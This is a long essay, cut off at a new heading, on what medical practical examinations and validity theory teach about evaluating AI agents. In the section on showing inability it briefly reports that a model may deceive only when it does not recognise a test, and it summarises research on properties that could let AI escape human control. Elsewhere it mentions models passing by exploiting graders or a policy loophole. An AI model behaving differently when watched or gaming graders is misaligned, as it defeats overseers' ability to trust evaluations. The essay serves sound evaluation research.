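# What professional performance examinations teach about building valid AI agent evaluations

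## How practical examinations and agent evaluations work

In a practical examination, a candidate does professional work under set conditions and an examiner scores it. Medicine, law and aviation use these examinations to help decide who may practice. An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools and act over many steps, and it is evaluated in much the same way. Testers set up a task, the agent attempts it, and a person or program scores the result. These scores now inform decisions about releasing models, as well as safety ratings and regulation.

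Medical educators have studied staged tasks for about fifty years, largely because they had to defend pass-fail decisions that many people thought unfair. Builders of agent evaluations work in a much younger field and have run into several of the same problems.

### From the long case to the station

The traditional test of clinical skill was the "long case", described in *The long case and its modifications* (Ponnamperuma, Karunathilake and colleagues, 2009). A candidate spent 30 to 60 minutes taking a real patient's history and doing a physical examination, with no examiner watching. The candidate then presented the findings to one or more examiners and answered their questions. Each candidate usually got a different patient, and the examiners marked without a checklist or a scale defining each mark.

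The result therefore depended on the examiner. In a 1960s Glasgow study, different examiners gave the same candidate substantially different marks. The result also depended on the patient, since one candidate might be assigned a patient who had a textbook illness and described it clearly, while the next might be assigned one who had a less typical illness and described it poorly.

Which patient a candidate gets can matter far more than which examiner. Intensive care specialists in Australia and New Zealand still sit a version of the old format, the "Hot Case", in which they see two patients for twenty minutes each, with a different pair of examiners for each patient. Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024) analyzed 592 of these cases in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*. Marks from two examiners at the same bedside had a correlation of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement,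 0 is none), while one candidate's marks on two patients had a correlation of only 0.30. The examiners had discussed their marks before recording them, so independent marks would probably have agreed less.

Ronald Harden and colleagues in Dundee and Glasgow published an alternative in 1975. They split the examination into stations around a hospital ward, and students moved to the next station every five minutes. Sixteen stations took 85 minutes, so 32 students could take the examination in two rounds in a morning. The stations were paired, so that students carried out a procedure at one and answered questions about the findings at the next.

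In one pair, the student first reads an instruction to take a history from a patient who came into hospital 24 hours earlier with acute breathlessness. A doctor whom the students have never met works from a brief to play the patient, Elizabeth Henderson, a 23-year-old nurse who has had asthma since childhood, uses an inhaler and smokes 10 to 15 cigarettes a day. Every student can get the same facts from the doctor, who can also score the student's technique. After five minutes, the student moves on to a list of statements to judge true or false: the patient is 26, she uses an inhaler, this is her third such admission. A right answer earns a mark, a wrong one loses a mark, and a blank scores zero. Students cannot go back, so they cannot use the statements to decide what to ask the patient. In one sitting, all 33 students answered correctly about the inhaler, but only 11 did so about the cigarettes.

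At other stations an examiner watched the student and filled in a checklist, with items such as whether the student felt the pulse in both arms and counted it against a watch. The examiners agreed beforehand on the checklists and the weight of each part, and the final score combined the answers with the checklist marks. Medical schools now call someone in Elizabeth Henderson's role a standardized patient, a person trained to portray a patient the same way for every candidate.

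Harden's group had one piece of evidence that switching to stations helped. Among students who took the traditional clinical examination, marks correlated only weakly with marks in the written papers (0.17 in one group and 0.21 in another). Among the 33 who went round the stations, the correlation was 0.63. The comparison cannot show whether this was because the stations removed much of the luck, so that real differences between students came through, or because the stations, half of which were question papers, tested the same factual knowledge as the written examination.

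The format did not yet have its present name. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, treats the 1975 article as a preliminary report and dates the name to his own 1977 dissertation, written while he worked with Harden in Dundee. He has a stake in the story, but he supports it with dated memos. By his account, the first OSCE took place in June 1977, when more than 100 final-year students went through 20 surgical stations in one morning. The students also sat a long case that afternoon. Harden's group had suggested keeping a long case because they worried that stations would cut the patient into compartments.

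A modern OSCE looks much like the early ones. *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* (Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues, 2016) covered 278 students at Mexico's national university. Each student went through 18 six-minute stations, ten of them on history-taking, with one examiner and one checklist per station. Doctors in Beijing have to pass an OSCE to get a residency certificate, according to *Evaluation of the objective structured clinical examination*. The United States, by contrast, dropped the twelve-patient clinical skills test from its national licensing program after the pandemic.

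Law and aviation also use performance tests. Many US states include one in the bar examination, where the candidate gets a file of facts and a small library of legal sources and has a fixed time to write a working document, such as a memo or a brief. An applicant for a pilot's license makes a check flight with an examiner, who calls for set maneuvers and judges them against published tolerances for things like altitude and speed.

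### One agent evaluation, from model to decision

τ-bench (the Greek letter tau) and its successor τ²-bench are sets of staged customer-service tasks, and an airline task from them shows the parts of an agent evaluation well.

The candidate consists of a *model*, which by itself only turns text into more text, and a *scaffold*, the software that passes messages to the model, carries out the tool calls it writes and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing both together.

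According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each *task* specifies a customer persona, with details such as frequent-flyer status, and an instruction, such as getting an earlier flight. A second language model plays the customer. The *environment* is a mock airline with databases, tools for reading and changing them, and a policy that the agent has to follow. The agent exchanges messages with the customer, looks things up, and makes changes until the conversation ends.

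The *grader*, in this case mostly a program, then evaluates the agent's work. On airline tasks, it compares the final state of the database with the correct state and checks that the agent told the customer what the task required. If the agent says it has booked a flight, the grader checks that the reservation exists. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to talk the customer through repairing a phone connection. For these tasks, the grader checks whether the customer's mobile data works.

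The *score* for one run is 1 or 0. A model's results vary from run to run, so testers usually repeat each task. For instance, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) used 50 airline tasks with three runs each, which gives 150 scores per system to average.

Both the simulated customer and the grader can go wrong. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, two annotators read 194 conversations and found 4 in which the simulated customer made an error that would make even a correct agent fail. That rate is low, but it counts only errors that block the task and doesn't measure how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones. On the grading side, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

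The *decision* comes last. An ordinary business may have to decide whether to let an agent act without a person checking. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organizations that run autonomous agents. Of the respondents, 56% said they already allowed some changes to live systems on automated evaluation results alone, or were building toward that within a year, down from 75% in July. In a higher-stakes case in September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework and delayed public access (Mathrubhumi, 2026).

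Most parts of the two kinds of test pair off, some more neatly than others.

| Practical examination | Agent evaluation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Agent system (model and scaffold) | Testers often choose the scaffold |
| Station | Task | Agent tasks vary far more in length |
| Standardized patient | Simulated user | Usually another language model |
| Ward and equipment | Environment | Software, which testers can reset exactly |
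| Examiner with a checklist | Grader | Many graders check only the end result |
| One student's turn at a station | One run, or trial | A student gets one turn, an agent can have many |
| Blueprint: the table of skills and situations to sample, and in what proportion | Plan for the task set | Anthropic suggests starting from 20 to 50 real failures, which is a looser plan |
| Cut score: the score at which the decision changes | Capability or safety threshold | A high score may count against release |
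| License | Release, restriction or permission to act alone | A license covers one person, a release covers every copy |

### Construct, reliability and validity

A *construct* is the ability or tendency that a score should reflect, for example skill at history-taking. Examiners infer this skill from the things they see a student do, such as asking a woman about cigarettes, because they can't see the skill itself.

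*Reliability* is the degree to which scores or rankings would stay the same if testers drew the tasks, graders or other conditions again. If a class takes ten stations on Monday and ten different but comparable ones on Tuesday, and the students rank in nearly the same order, the examination is reliable. Researchers express reliability as a number from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Medical examiners generally want at least 0.8 when a career depends on the result, but the two Hot Cases reach 0.42.

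*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports what people conclude from a score. Rotthoff, Kadmon and Harendza (2021), in *It does not have to be either or!*, describe a student who can draw blood from a training model. The student's mark is decent evidence that they know the steps, but weaker evidence that they can draw blood from a patient whose veins are hard to find. Because the same score can be valid for one claim and not for another, someone has to defend each inference between the performance and the decision. Michael Kane's widely used framework identifies four such inferences.

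A test can be highly reliable and still have little validity. According to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, auditors found that some tasks in the original τ-bench required no change to the database and didn't check the agent's reply. An agent that did nothing would pass these tasks on every run, but an airline couldn't use the score to learn how the agent treats customers.

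### Where a model differs from a medical student

*Testers can rerun a model, and anyone who holds it can copy it.* A student who repeats a station remembers it, so a medical school cannot measure how often the same student would pass that station with no memory of earlier attempts. Testers can measure this rate for a model, which normally starts fresh on each attempt, provided that they have reset the environment. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network. The model completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22 steps. Knowing this rate is useful because an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. However, repeated runs cover only one task, and success on one case only weakly predicts success on another, which medical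 educators call case specificity. Copying also makes a mistake more serious, because every copy of a released model has the same flaw, while a wrongly licensed doctor endangers only that doctor's patients.

*Models have no shared training or supervised practice.* Before their final examination, the students in Mexico City had done two years of basic science, two and a half years of clinical courses, most of a full-time year in hospitals and a practice OSCE. A two-hour test can be enough for them because the testers already know a good deal about them, including that they have handled hundreds of routine cases under supervision. Developers train models in different ways, and the closest equivalent to that supervised work is a record of how an earlier version behaved in use. Without such records, the evaluation has to provide the evidence that in medicine comes from the whole course of training,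 and testers cannot assume that an agent that handles a hard refund will also handle an easy one.

*The "candidates" are few and closely related.* Hoffman and colleagues had 296 candidate attempts. AISI's chart of results on its network attack compares a handful of models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. Successive models from one company probably share data, methods and blind spots, so they are more alike than a random intake of students. Reliability depends on how much the candidates differ, so a set of tasks that easily separates a weak model from a strong one may fail to separate two neighboring versions. If models that score well on one skill also score well on another, the cause may be their common origin, and the pattern may not hold for the next model.

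*Developers can change the system after the test.* A doctor's skills change slowly after licensing, but a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools within days and keep the name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. That gap alone is weak evidence of a change, because if the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would get six or more about one time in five. The newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, that no earlier model had completed, which makes a real change more likely. Changes to the scaffold or the grader can also affect a score even when the model stays the same. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another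 agent benchmark. After Anthropic fixed faults in the tasks and grading and used a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. Anthropic made these changes together, so the two scores don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

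## Stating the claim and the inferences behind it

A score cannot support a decision until someone writes down what it is meant to show. Suppose an agent passes 80% of a set of airline tasks. Someone might conclude that it will pass about 80% of new tasks written to the same plan, that it will satisfy 80% of real customers, or that an airline can let it work unsupervised. Each conclusion after the first needs evidence that the previous one does not need.

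### Kane's procedure

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, pointed out that test developers had plenty of advice on how to collect each kind of validity evidence but very little on which kind to collect, which encouraged them to collect whatever was easiest. He proposed writing out the reasoning from score to decision as an argument and using its doubtful steps to decide what to study. He published the method as a journal article in 1992 and set it out at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013).

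His running example is a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course.

1. *Write down the interpretation and the use.* The college interprets the score as a measure of a student's algebra. It uses the score to send students at or above a cut score to calculus and everyone else to the remedial course.
2. *List the inferences and the assumptions behind them.* The college assumes that calculus students need algebra, that the test covers the algebra they need without much error, and that the cut score is in the right place. It also makes assumptions that are easy to miss, such as that the remedial course works and that students who passed the test would gain little from taking it.
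3. *Test the weakest assumptions first.* Hardly anyone doubts that calculus requires algebra, so another study of that would add almost nothing. The cut score is much easier to doubt. The college should find out whether students above it usually succeed in calculus and students below it usually don't.
4. *Narrow the claim to what survives.* Suppose the college also used the test to place students in science courses, and found that scores did not predict how they did there. It could drop that use and keep the others.

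Nobody can test every assumption, because each check rests on further assumptions. Kane lets evaluators take some for granted until they have a specific reason to doubt them.

A failed assumption undermines only the claims that rest on it. If the test depended heavily on reading skill, the college could no longer say much about anyone's algebra or readiness for calculus. If the calculus teacher taught the necessary algebra in class, the college would lose its claim about readiness but could still make its claim about algebra. In 2013 Kane stated the general rule that validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it.

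Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the rule with the PSA blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because many men without cancer have high readings, the results lead to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. The test is still useful for monitoring men after treatment.

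How much evidence a claim needs depends on how far it goes beyond what the testers measured. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is decent evidence that it can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, and anyone can check by giving it some. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The researchers call something that testers can measure directly, like accuracy on the textbook problems, a *criterion*, whereas mathematical reasoning is a construct. They also distinguish claims that go straight from one measurement to another from claims that pass through a construct. "This agent solves hard puzzles, so it reasons well, so it will handle refunds" is the second kind, and whoever makes it has to defend both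 the inference from puzzles to reasoning and the inference from reasoning to refunds.

### The four inferences

Each of the four inferences in Kane's framework rests on a different assumption.

| Inference | Typical assumption | Evidence that supports it | Finding that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from performance to score | The score captures what mattered in the performance | Experts chose the scoring items, and trained graders agree | An agent that does nothing passes |
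| Generalization: from score to similar tasks | The tasks represent all those the testers could have set | A blueprint, enough varied tasks, and consistent scores across them | Scores fall sharply on new tasks written to the same plan |
| Extrapolation: from test to practice | Those who do better on the test do better at work | Scores correlate with measures of real work | High scorers do no better at work than low scorers |
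| Decision: from practice to action | Acting on the score does more good than harm | Better outcomes after the decision than under the alternatives | The decision causes harm that outweighs its benefits |

Even with this list, researchers often collect the wrong evidence. Cook and Hatala reviewed 417 studies of simulation-based medical tests and found that 306 of them compared experts with novices. Of those, 138 offered no other evidence of validity. A difference between experts and novices is weak evidence of validity because experts are better at many things. If a test of stitching wounds measured sterile technique instead, senior surgeons would still beat students. AI developers can make the same mistake when they cite a newer model's higher score as evidence that a test is valid. The newer model is probably better at most things, so it would score higher on a bad test as well.

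The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Cook and Hatala use the example of lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back to draw spinal fluid. New doctors practice on a model, and their teachers want to know who is ready to try it on a patient under supervision. They can use an existing checklist, whose items experts based on an analysis of the procedure. Raters using it agree well, and more experienced doctors score higher. Nobody had directly compared scores on the model with performance on patients, but Cook and Hatala judge the evidence good enough for a supervised first attempt. They conclude that the same evidence would not be enough to certify neurologists to do the procedure alone. For that, examiners would need a wider range of simulated patients and a stronger link to real practice. Gordon, Rencic and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing the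 assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, state the general rule that validity evidence does not "travel" with a test to a new population or use.

### From one transcript to a release

In this invented example, an airline wants an agent to change and cancel bookings without staff checking its work. The airline writes down its claim: "This agent, with this scaffold and our current policy, handles change and cancellation requests correctly, so it may act on them unchecked." It tests the agent on 100 change tasks and 100 cancellation tasks with simulated customers.

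*Scoring.* In one transcript, a customer asks to cancel a trip. The agent checks the fare rules, cancels the booking and tells her the refund will arrive in two days, although the airline's refunds take ten. The grading program gives the run a 1 because the database ends up in the correct state. Staff read all 184 runs the program passed and find 12 in which the agent told the customer something false. The airline counts these as failures, which leaves 94 successes on changes and 78 on cancellations.

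*Generalization.* The change tasks cover 50 different situations, but the cancellation tasks come from only five templates, with the names and dates swapped. Testers write 100 more tasks of each kind, all based on new situations. The agent passes 92 of the change tasks but only 55 of the cancellation tasks, so the airline drops cancellations from the claim.

*Extrapolation.* The simulated customers each ask about one booking and answer questions clearly. Over a month, the agent proposes an action for each of 500 real change requests while staff handle them as usual. Its proposal is right for 372 of the 400 requests about a single booking and for 60 of the 100 that involve several. The airline narrows the claim again, to requests about a single booking. Because staff talk to the real customers, this check can't show whether the agent would tell them anything false, and that still needs to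 be tested.

*Decision.* The agent gets 93% of single-booking changes right. To decide whether to release it, the airline also has to ask how serious the other 7% are, how often its own staff make mistakes, and what alternatives it has. Most of the errors are wrong flights or wrong prices, so the airline decides that the customer must confirm the flight and price before the agent changes anything. This adds the assumption that customers notice when the details are wrong, which the airline should also test.

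The remaining claim is much narrower than the original. The agent may change single bookings after the customer confirms, staff handle everything else, and the airline repeats the tests whenever someone replaces the model or scaffold. The example follows the order of the inferences, but a company on a tight budget should start with the assumption it trusts least, which here is probably that simulated customers behave like real ones.

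### What a benchmark can show about progress

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's procedure to machine-learning benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule and a public ranking. They write the general form as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The scores and the assumptions together imply the conclusion, so anyone who rejects an assumption can reject the conclusion without disputing the scores. The four steps closely follow Kane's: define the inference, specify the conditions under which it holds, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and constrain the inference to fit.

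They keep the generalization, extrapolation and decision inferences and add *conceptualization*, the step from a benchmark to the broader task it represents, but they have no separate scoring inference. Leaving out scoring makes sense for benchmarks where a program only compares a predicted label with a stored one, but an agent evaluation needs it because the grader has to judge a long, open-ended performance.

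Their main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The lowest reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. When other researchers rebuilt the test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Sixteen models also kept nearly the same order on other image collections. The scoring rule also had flaws. About a fifth of the images had more than one plausible label, and a model got credit if any of its five guesses matched the stored label, so it could label a dog "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and be marked correct.

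Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore keep the claim that ImageNet ranks models well but drop the claim that its error rates hold elsewhere. A company choosing between two AI agents may only need to know which is better. But to decide whether either is safe to release, it needs to know how good each one is, and ImageNet couldn't support that kind of claim.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

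Freiesleben and Zezulka's other example is the claim that some life outcomes can't be predicted. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used data on more than 4,200 families from six rounds of interviews to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, including their school grades and whether their household faced material hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores among 160 entries were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. These outcomes may be unpredictable, but before concluding that, researchers would have to rule out that the 160 models were too similar, that there were too few families, or that the interviews missed something important.

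Developers often use AI safety evaluations to show that a dangerous skill is absent, whereas a license certifies that a skill is present. An agent that really breaks into a test network has shown that it can. An agent that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, run out of time, lacked a tool, or been given an impossible task. *Elicitation* is the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance, and weak elicitation can look exactly like inability. Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score more than doubled after Anthropic's fixes, so its first score would have been a very poor estimate of the model's limit.

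The same flaw can therefore do little harm in one evaluation and be dangerous in another. A weak scaffold lowers a booking agent's score, which makes the airline too cautious about using it and costs the airline some money. In a test of whether a model can attack networks, a weak scaffold makes the model look safer than it is. Leaked answers raise scores, so they make the booking agent look better than it is and the network-attack model look more dangerous than it is.

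To support a claim of inability, testers first have to show that the task works, ideally by having a person complete it in the same environment and checking that the grader passes the result. They then need to try hard to get the model to succeed, with several scaffolds, generous time limits and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They also need to read the failed runs. A failure is some evidence of inability if the agent had every tool it needed and kept choosing the wrong approach, but not if it got stuck on a broken login page. Failure on an easier version of the task, with hints, is more convincing than failure on the full version. Even so, the claim covers only the methods that testers tried, and a model that never succeeded in testing could still have a low success rate, which may be enough for an attacker who can retry thousands of times.

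It is even harder to show that a model lacks a tendency, such as a tendency to deceive. A model that can deceive may do so only in situations the evaluators didn't set up, or only when it doesn't recognize that it is being tested.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence from 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and copying itself without help. Three raters judged each study using the validity framework of Salaudeen and colleagues. No study gave strong grounds for expecting its result to hold in real use, and none was strong enough to support a firm judgment that a property was present. Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a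 probability.

Only one study supported a firm negative judgment, and it concerned situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself. Stricter scoring made the overall rating for that property "highly implausible", but more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues also note that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, so the evidence for a capability may be weak even if the capability exists. The models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, so even a sound negative result would be weak evidence about today's models.

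### When sound studies do not join up

The evidence for a release often comes from several organizations. A developer publishes a benchmark score, someone else builds an application on the model, and a customer studies how well its staff catch the application's errors. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that these studies can each be sound and still not jointly support the conclusion people draw from them. Kane had written that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, and Reynolds adds that someone first has to check that the separate inferences connect.

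He illustrates this with legal research. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos from an application that searches for cases itself. Both results could be true and one in five checked memos could still have a serious defect, because the application missed a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow. Neither result would reveal this, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers checked only the citations in the memos.

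To find such gaps, Reynolds compares the end of one study with the start of the next on five features: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of these differ, someone needs to supply evidence to bridge the difference. The two studies in the legal example differ on several of them, since one tests a model on supplied texts and the other tests an application with lawyers checking its citations.

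Two studies can match on all five features and still give a wrong answer together. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft, and Z the state of the memo after review. To predict the final memo from the benchmark score, an evaluator needs

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

For each possible state of the draft, the evaluator multiplies the probability of that state by the chance of the final result given that draft and that benchmark score, then adds up the products. A typical review study provides only P(Z | D), which averages over all the systems. The evaluator can safely substitute this average if reviewers do equally well on defective drafts from high-scoring and low-scoring systems.

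A system with a higher benchmark score can produce worse final work if reviewers catch its defects less often. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos. The higher-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts and the lower-scoring one produces 40. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that one defective memo from the higher scorer and four from the lower scorer will remain after review. But suppose the lower scorer's defects are all made-up citations, which reviewers always catch, and the higher scorer's are all missing cases, which they catch half the time. Then five defective memos remain from the higher scorer and none from the lower scorer.

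Testing the actual workflow is often better. Reynolds constructs a case in which an employment-law group in Ontario tests a research assistant on two kinds of request, 200 of each. The group decides beforehand to accept defects in at most 3% of final memos. For questions about whether a termination clause is enforceable, lawyers' review cuts the number of defective memos from 38 to 1. For questions about how much notice a dismissed worker should get, review cuts the number only from 52 to 18, and two citations that can't be traced to a source remain. The group can defend using the assistant for termination clauses but not for notice periods, although both are "employment law". The study tested only one system, so it can't show whether the developer's benchmark predicted these results, but the group can make its decision without the benchmark.

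A gap like this has already misled buyers. Vendors advertised that their legal research tools produced no made-up content because the tools searched trusted databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, who found such content in more than 17% of answers from tools by two major vendors.

### Messick and two objections

Samuel Messick's 1989 account of validity is the main alternative to Kane's that medical educators use. Messick treated validity as a single overall judgment about both the conclusions drawn from test scores and the actions based on them. That judgment draws on five kinds of evidence: the content of the test, the way people respond to it and graders record their responses, the relationships among its parts, its relationship to other measures, and its consequences. An evaluator who goes through this list may notice missing evidence, such as a check on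 whether an agent passed by exploiting the grader. However, as Cook and Hatala point out, the list gives little help in deciding which evidence matters most. Kane's chain of inferences helps more with that decision, and evaluators can use Messick's categories to identify evidence for each inference.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues objected in 2004 that validity belongs to the test itself. On their view, a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. A thermometer measures temperature because heat moves the mercury, however people use the reading. They argued that extending validity to decisions and their consequences mixes a factual question about measurement with ethics and policy.

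Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that the two views are compatible. Borsboom describes what has to be true for a test to measure something, and Kane describes how people can justify the conclusions they draw from it. Borsboom's standard is also hard to apply to language models. Freiesleben (2026) writes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers have traced the mechanisms inside models for narrow operations such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Still, some claims depend on causes. Uuk and colleagues question whether models in deception experiments were pursuing a goal or following a pattern that an artificial prompt suggested. The answer affects whether the models would deceive anyone in other situations, so an evaluator who claims they would has to address it.

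Freiesleben instead objects that Kane's approach leaves words like "reasoning" too poorly defined. An evaluator can list inferences from a reasoning score without saying what reasoning is. He would start with a *nomological network*, an idea introduced by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, which defines an ability by its expected relationships to tasks and other abilities. In one theory of human abilities, for example, people who reason well should also tend to have good working memory. If models' scores on a reasoning benchmark don't fit the expected pattern, either the benchmark or the theory needs to change.

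Reynolds replies that he uses Kane's method to check inferences and doesn't claim that a model possesses reasoning. Even a perfect definition of reasoning wouldn't show that lawyers catch an application's errors. Freiesleben acknowledges that Kane himself said claims about theoretical constructs usually need such a network. The objection therefore has little force against the airline, which can state its claim in terms of bookings and refunds, but much more against a safety policy that sets limits on "deception" or "autonomous replication". Uuk and colleagues found two studies of autonomous replication that pointed in opposite directions. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to tell whether such studies disagree about the same ability or measured different ones.

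## Choosing and writing the tasks

The tasks have to sample the full range of work described in the written claim. The airline's five cancellation templates covered only part of it. Medical examiners try to avoid this mistake by deciding what to test before anyone writes a station.

### How examiners build a set of stations

Examiners start by finding out what the job involves. Dizon, Malcolm and colleagues built a five-station examination in Ottawa for trainee endocrinologists, who treat hormone disorders (*Assessing the validity of an OSCE*, 2021). They wanted to cover rare, urgent or complex conditions that a trainee might never see on the wards. They asked all 13 Canadian program directors and 29 recent graduates which conditions mattered most, and half replied. A second round of ranking produced five topics, including thyroid storm, a life-threatening surge of thyroid hormone. One specialist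 wrote the cases and three others reviewed them.

Expert opinion was a sensible guide here because thyroid storms rarely appear in records of everyday practice. Records are a better guide to common work. For example, an airline can read a few hundred of last year's requests and count how often customers asked for each kind of help.

Examiners then draw up the blueprint. Khan, Gaunt and colleagues (2013), in *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, describe it as a grid with skills along one side and medical problems along the other. Their sample blueprint spreads ten stations over four topics and three skills. Acute medicine gets one station, so the examination doesn't test the other two skills on acutely ill patients. A medical school can accept such gaps if it tests those skills elsewhere. Some schools add rules to the grid. According to *Feasibility and implementation of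 a final year Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, Hannover Medical School requires at least half the stations to include a practical skill from a fixed list, such as giving an injection or reading an ECG. Without such a rule, writers could fill an examination with conversations, which need less equipment.

Next, writers fill the cells, all using one template so that no candidate loses marks over an unfamiliar format. In the template from Khan and colleagues, the writer tells the candidate their role, what has already happened, what to do and what they don't have to do, such as a general physical examination when there is no time for one. The examiner gets a list of facts to give out on request and facts to hold back. The patient gets a script with set answers to particular questions. Other examiners then review the station in a workshop that its author attends.

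Standardized patients need training before they portray a case. *Standardized Patient Practices*, a survey of 61 programs, found that the programs required 2 to 20 hours of it, with an average of 5.5. In *Unannounced standardized patients*, a study that sent actors into a clinic, each actor trained for four hours on the case and three on the checklist for scoring the visit, then did a practice visit with a senior doctor.

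Finally, examiners pilot the station, either in a mock examination or as an unscored station in a real one. In the second case they tell candidates that one station won't count, but not which one. They redesign any station that causes trouble and pilot it again.

Deciding which stations are faulty takes some judgment. In the Ottawa examination, all ten candidates fell below the pass mark at the station on Graves' disease in pregnancy, including the five endocrinology trainees, who all passed overall. The likeliest fault is the pass mark, which was 7.4 out of 10, against 4.5 to 6.4 at the other stations. The station's average score was not the lowest, and its scores tracked total scores more closely than those at any other station (a correlation of 0.93), so removing it because of its failure rate alone might have meant losing a useful station. Pell, Fuller and colleagues (2010), in *How to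 measure the quality of the OSCE*, complain that few papers report more than one or two measures of quality.

The evidence for this procedure is weaker than its wide use suggests. *Strengthening the planning and design of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* (Nyangeni, ten Ham-Baloyi and van Rooyen, 2024) recommended seven steps to a South African nursing college and graded the support for each. Blueprinting was supported by non-experimental studies and expert opinion, and piloting by expert opinion alone. Some of the best evidence for careful station writing now comes from AI, where builders of large benchmarks often skipped it and auditors later counted the resulting errors.

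### A blueprint for an agent

Suppose the airline starts again with a blueprint for 100 tasks.

| Request | Customer gives correct details | Details missing or wrong | Policy forbids the request | Booking system fails partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a flight | 16 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Cancel and refund | 14 | 8 | 8 | **0** |
| Add a bag or seat | 16 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Nobody has written a task in which the system fails partway through a cancellation, perhaps because the mock refund tool never goes down. In real use, the agent might cancel the ticket, get an error from the refund tool, and then either leave the customer without a refund or refund her twice. It could do this every time and still pass all 100 tasks, so "The agent handles cancellations" would be too broad a claim. The airline can write tasks for the empty cell, or it can limit the claim to times when the system is working and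 have staff take over after any error. Claims about the cells with two and four tasks also need care, because a few successes are weak evidence about a whole kind of problem.

The number of tasks in each cell also affects the average pass rate. System failures make up 6% of these tasks but might affect only 1% of real requests. Testers have good reason to add tasks on rare, serious problems, but then the plain average no longer estimates how often the agent will succeed in practice. To estimate that, they can multiply each cell's pass rate by that cell's share of real requests and add the results. The sum can't cover the empty cell because it has no pass rate.

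Public benchmarks have empty cells too. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with a list of model capabilities drawn from the EU AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6% went to models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% to reliable performance. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development got none. Researchers study some of these capabilities in separate experiments, including those that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, but a high score on the public benchmarks is no evidence of whether a model has them.

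A benchmark can also include every kind of task and still get the proportions wrong. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that officials spend only a small part of their time on discretionary decisions. Studies often attribute the failures of government algorithms to too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. The researchers used a language model to help check 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks against six criteria, and found no benchmark that met them all. The criteria were demanding, since they also required tasks relevant to the public sector and reports of cost and fairness. Still, a government agency that wants all this will have to write at least some of its own tasks.

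### Tasks that measure something else

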